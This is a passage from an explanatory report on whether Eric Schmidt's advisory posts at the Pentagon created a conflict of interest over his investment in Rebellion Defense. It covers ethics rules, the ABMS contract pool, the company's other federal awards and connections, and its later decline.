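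A waiver would have left a clearer record, because the appointing official must issue it in writing before the adviser takes part, send a copy to the Office of Government Ethics and release it to anyone who asks, with redactions if necessary. Neither Guyer nor Winters mentions a waiver for Schmidt, and Warren had to ask the Pentagon whether one existed. Without a waiver, Schmidt had to stay out of every particular matter that would directly and predictably affect Rebellion.

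The Pentagon could also have told Schmidt to sell his interest or leave Rebellion's board. Agencies can do this when recusal would keep someone from too much of the job, and they normally allow no more than 90 days to comply. Schmidt was still on the board after both of his government posts had ended, so the Pentagon evidently did not make him leave. Officials may have decided that recusal was enough, or may not have examined the investment closely.

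### EPIC's lawsuit

EPIC sued the AI commission for failing to act on EPIC's requests for records and open meetings. In December 2019, the court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission. A second ruling six months later opened the commission's meetings.

In its fourth batch of records, dated April 30, 2020, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) released slides on its legal mandate and reporting deadlines. EPIC also received presentations that outside groups had made to the commission. One treated AI policy as a direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting AI too slowly. Another proposed combining AI with psychology to analyze video interviews and track behavior. These documents help show where the commission got its ideas, but not how it handled Schmidt's investments.

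The Tech Transparency Project later used the same records law to obtain emails that raise a different ethics issue. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A commission research director agreed to help. Special government employees may not ask subordinates to spend official time on private business, so the request may have broken the rules. But the emails do not show what the staff recommended, and the trip had no known connection to Rebellion.

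### Attempts to change the rules

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards in January 2021 and ordered a "zero-based review" of them. Schmidt had left the Defense Innovation Board four months earlier. Warren wrote to Austin that March to praise the suspension and urge him to check that board members were following the ethics rules.

The Defense Innovation Board survived the review. Reilly reported in *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon* (2022) that its members were due to meet on October 17, 2022, for the first time in two years, with former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg as chair. One new member, former congressman Mac Thornberry, was also a director of CAE, which sells flight simulators and training to armed forces. So the Pentagon was still willing to appoint directors of its suppliers, and section 208 attributed CAE's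 interests to Thornberry as it had attributed Rebellion's to Schmidt. It is unclear whether the review changed any ethics policy, and Warren was still asking Austin about that in December 2022.

Warren's own proposal, the Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, was a bill in the Congress that ended in January 2021 and did not become law. It would have required agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for members of their advisory committees, which would have answered one of the main open questions about Schmidt. It would also have put special government employees under the same ethics laws as other federal employees. This would have mattered less in his case because the basic prohibition in section 208 already applies to both groups, though it might have ended the special waiver for committee members. As Warren describes them, neither change would stop a committee chair who invests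 in AI from recommending that the government spend more on it.

Opponents of stricter rules usually argue that they would keep experts away. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledges in its guidance that special government employees provide "critical expertise" and that many of them, as experts, have outside interests. An investor may well turn down an unpaid, part-time post that carries all the restrictions placed on a full-time official. The argument applies less strongly to publishing recusals, because advisers would give up some privacy but could keep their investments.

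The rules have changed little since Schmidt's time. Congress amended section 208 in December 2022, but only to update its references to other laws. The Pentagon has replaced the Defense Innovation Board with the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which had 33 members after a round of appointments in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Members from outside government still serve as special government employees.

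## Whether Rebellion gained from the connection

On November 4, 2020, the Pentagon announced that Rebellion had won a contract with a $950 million ceiling for the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), the Air Force's part of the plan to link sensors and commanders across the services. Guyer wrote that it could grow into the company's biggest award. It is the first contract to examine for any evidence that Schmidt's government posts won Rebellion business.

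### The $950 million contract

The sum is misleading because a contract ceiling is the most the government could ever pay, and this contract gave Rebellion little more than the right to compete for later work. According to C4ISRNet's *US Air Force awards ABMS contracts to another 24 vendors*, the Air Force invited proposals in February 2020 to build a pool of companies. After technical discussions, it would publish narrower requests that only those companies could answer. The winners would receive task orders, which would provide almost all the money. A company that never won one was guaranteed only $1,000 over five years.

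Rebellion was one of 24 companies that joined the pool that day, alongside Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. By then the Air Force had admitted 93 companies in five rounds. HigherGov's *FA861221D0083*, a database entry for another company's contract from the same day, gives the number of bids as 100. If that figure covers all five rounds, the Air Force admitted nearly every bidder.

Accounts differ on whether each company had its own ceiling. C4ISRNet says the contracts were worth up to $950 million each, but the Pentagon's announcement, which HigherGov reproduces, says the 24 companies received them "collectively". A shared ceiling is more plausible, because separate ceilings for 93 companies would total about $88 billion and the Air Force had requested only $3.3 billion for the whole program. The U.S. Air Force's *Broad Agency Announcement for Advanced Battle Management Systems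 (ABMS)* (2021), a notice of later awards, also gives $950 million as the total. One company could in theory have received all of it, but an equal split among 93 would have given each about $10 million.

It is unclear how much the Air Force paid Rebellion beyond the guaranteed $1,000. Two other companies from the same round received very little. The Air Force had committed $3,800 to Rhombus Power when the ordering period was almost over, and HigherGov lists $2,390 for another company. These two may not be typical of the 93, but they show that a place in the pool could be worth only a few thousand dollars.

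Schmidt had left the Defense Innovation Board seven weeks before the award, but he was still its chairman when the Air Force opened the competition in February, and he chaired the AI commission throughout. Neither body helped choose the winners, however, and the Pentagon said the awards resulted from "fair and open competition". With so many winners, Rebellion would have had little need of Schmidt's influence to be selected.

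### Other federal work

Rebellion's other known awards from its early years were small. The best list is in a second investigation by Guyer, Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022). It gives amounts for four awards but dates only one, so some of the money may have come after 2021.

| Work | Date | Sum | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the ABMS pool | November 2020 | $1,000 guaranteed | Further payments unclear | C4ISRNet |
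| Project Maven subcontract to analyze captured material, such as data from enemy phones | Early 2021 | $700,000 | Rebellion stopped the work, according to two former employees | Vox |
| Coloring satellite images so that AI can label them, also related to Maven | By December 2022 | $650,000 | Still under way in December 2022 | Vox |
| Similar image work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | By December 2022 | $600,000 | The Pentagon ended it after a failed experiment, according to a former official; Rebellion disputes this | Vox |
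| Subcontract to modernize surveillance systems for US Special Operations Command | By December 2022 | $633,600 | Small compared with other contractors' shares | Vox |

The four awards that Vox lists total about $2.6 million. The Naval Postgraduate School, Special Operations Command and the Air Force also bought licenses for Nova, Rebellion's cybersecurity product, but Vox gives no prices. Guyer does not identify any award from 2019.

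Neither Guyer's two investigations nor Warren's letter shows Schmidt taking part in a decision on any of these awards. This is only modest evidence in his favor, because agencies rarely publish records of how they choose a supplier, and a private conversation with an official might leave no record.

Rebellion's contract with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center is the easiest to connect to Schmidt, because General Shanahan, the center's first head, called Schmidt a mentor. But the contract is undated, so Shanahan may have left before the center signed it. And if the former official is right about how the contract ended, the center did not protect Rebellion when the work went badly.

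A simpler explanation for the Maven subcontract is the size of Rebellion's offer. The company pledged five to six times the resources that the subcontract would bring in, or roughly $3.5 million to $4.2 million for a $700,000 job, hoping that success would lead to sales elsewhere in the government. A lead contractor, which normally chooses the subcontractors, would find such an offer attractive whoever sat on Rebellion's board. The former employees said the development team became frustrated with the terms and with how little data it could use. Rebellion would not comment on specific contracts.

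### Rebellion's other connections

Rebellion had many contacts of its own through the former Pentagon officials who founded and ran it, and it promised investors a permanent team of "national defense bureaucracy hackers". It also hired Jane Lee, who had advised Senator Mitch McConnell on government spending bills and became the company's link to Congress.

Other directors and investors were well connected too. Ted Schlein, a venture capitalist on Rebellion's board, was a trustee of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed investment firm, and knew what kinds of technology spy agencies were backing. Nick Sinai, another director, had been U.S. deputy chief technology officer under President Obama.

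Days after the November 2020 election, Joe Biden's transition team named two Rebellion employees to the groups preparing for the change of government. Victor Garcia helped coordinate the work on the Defense Department, and David Holmes did the same for the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. No major defense contractor had an employee in these groups. In January 2021, David Recordon, who had advised Rebellion in its early days, became the White House's director of technology. He returned to the company as chief technology officer in September 2022.

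These appointments gave Rebellion prestige and perhaps useful contacts, but they cannot explain its place in the ABMS pool, because the Pentagon announced that award the day after the election. Guyer does not show that Schmidt arranged the appointments, though Schmidt had his own ties to Biden's circle and had spoken at a campaign fundraiser that September.

Guyer also argues that Rebellion won government awards partly by paying for research that recommended products like its own. In 2020, the company funded a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The task force urged greater use of machine learning to collect and analyze intelligence. Avril Haines, its co-chair, became Biden's director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, listed on its website as a senior adviser, became deputy defense secretary. A CSIS spokesperson told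 Guyer, "We stand behind the independence of our scholars and the quality of their analysis."

Guyer does not trace any award to the task force, so his claim that the funding brought in contracts is speculative. Like the AI commission's advice, the task force's work could increase demand for AI in general, which would also help Rebellion's competitors. But Rebellion could have funded the task force without Schmidt's help.

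These connections cannot be completely separated from Schmidt. Ash Carter, for example, had given both Lynch and Schmidt their Pentagon posts before he advised Rebellion. Schmidt's name may also have helped the company attract other investors and employees. Still, a startup with this many former officials would probably have got meetings at the Pentagon without him.

### Decline and restructuring

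Rebellion grew from about 85 employees in late 2020 to about 300 in 2022, but its sales did not keep up. Guyer found only about $5.5 million in public military contracts for 2022. Contracting experts told him that a company would eventually need about $100 million in government work to justify a billion-dollar valuation like Rebellion's. BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had roughly $16 million that year.

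Seven former employees spoke to Guyer anonymously. Two said Rebellion's products were not ready for the market, and two said the US military was not using any of them in the field. One engineer said the company did not "really have any AI products". Three agreed that Nova worked. Rebellion called its technology "proven", disputed the claim about use in the field and said it had paying customers for all its products. *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup*, a podcast by Patja, McBrien and Guyer (2022) for the legal affairs site Lawfare, introduced Rebellion as a former "darling" of the industry that now looked less like Apple than like Theranos, the failed blood-testing company.

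The company's worst setback came in March 2023, when an expected Pentagon contract worth tens of millions of dollars fell through. The contract was for software to help commanders assess battlefield threats. Lynch told the staff the news, and the company laid off about 90 people, according to *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, an online summary of a press investigation from that year. Lynch had forecast between $50 million and almost $100 million in total contract value for 2023, but insiders put the actual figure at about $20 million. By September, Lynch had left at the board's request, the British operation had closed and Ben FitzGerald was chief executive. A Rebellion spokesperson said the Pentagon had not awarded the contract to anyone, and called the episode an example of how hard it is for startups to sell to the department.

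That summary puts Rebellion's publicly disclosed contracts at $7.2 million for 2022 and 2023 combined. Best of AI, which summarizes what appears to be the same investigation, gives the same figure for 2023 alone. Either way, the total is small for a company that had raised more than $200 million. The figure excludes any secret contracts, and Rebellion would not discuss the full extent of its government work. Best of AI also reports that many agencies had only tried Nova for free and then dropped it. But the company said its annual contract value had risen by 50 percent that year, and an anonymous investor said it had enough money to last for several years.

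Rebellion did win some work under FitzGerald. In February 2024, it announced a subcontract on Project Overmatch, the Navy's part of the same plan to connect the services. The lead contractor was Fuse, an engineering and design firm. In April, the company announced another subcontract, to use Nova for automated security tests of web applications on Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. A year later, it announced that the Navy had expanded its contract. The AI commission had closed more than two years before the first of these deals, so Rebellion could evidently find military customers when Schmidt no longer chaired either body.

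In 2026, the company apparently turned to radar under the name Rebellion Industries. It is unclear whether this is the same company renamed or a successor that took over some of its business.

It is also unclear who owns Rebellion now. Lynch was still one of its largest shareholders after he left, according to Best of AI. Innovation Endeavors has not said publicly whether it kept its stake, sold it or wrote it off. It is not clear whether Schmidt was still on the board when it pushed Lynch out.

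### What weak sales can prove

The legal test for a conflict of interest depends on what an adviser stood to gain when he took part in a matter, even if he later lost money. Rebellion's poor sales therefore do not rule out a conflict for Schmidt.

Rebellion's sales figures are strong evidence against the idea that Schmidt could steer large contracts to the company, since it won only a few million dollars of known work in the years when he had the most influence. His posts may still have helped in a smaller way. Without him, Rebellion might have won even less or taken longer to learn what the Pentagon wanted, but there is no direct evidence of either.

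If Schmidt's government posts helped Rebellion, they may have helped it more with investors than with the Pentagon. In its first two financing rounds, Rebellion raised many times what it is known to have earned from the government by then. One former employee told Guyer, "They just keep raising money." Investors were betting on future military demand for AI, and having a director who chaired two bodies that promoted such demand presumably reassured them. But Schmidt's fame as a technology executive and his large fortune might have reassured them just as much.

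An investor can profit before a company sells anything. By Rebellion's second funding round, while Schmidt still chaired the AI commission, Innovation Endeavors' stake was probably worth much more on paper than in 2019. The firm would have made a cash profit only if it sold shares at a good price, and there is no public record that it did.

Strong sales would not have proved a conflict either. In September 2026, Perennial Autonomy, a drone maker that Schmidt founded in 2023, came first in the long-distance attack category of a Pentagon competition in which military operators tested the drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon ordered 8,000 of the company's drones and had already given it a separate $500 million contract that year (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).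 It is unclear whether Schmidt held a government post at the time. If he did not, he would not have had the kind of conflict that critics saw in his Rebellion investment.
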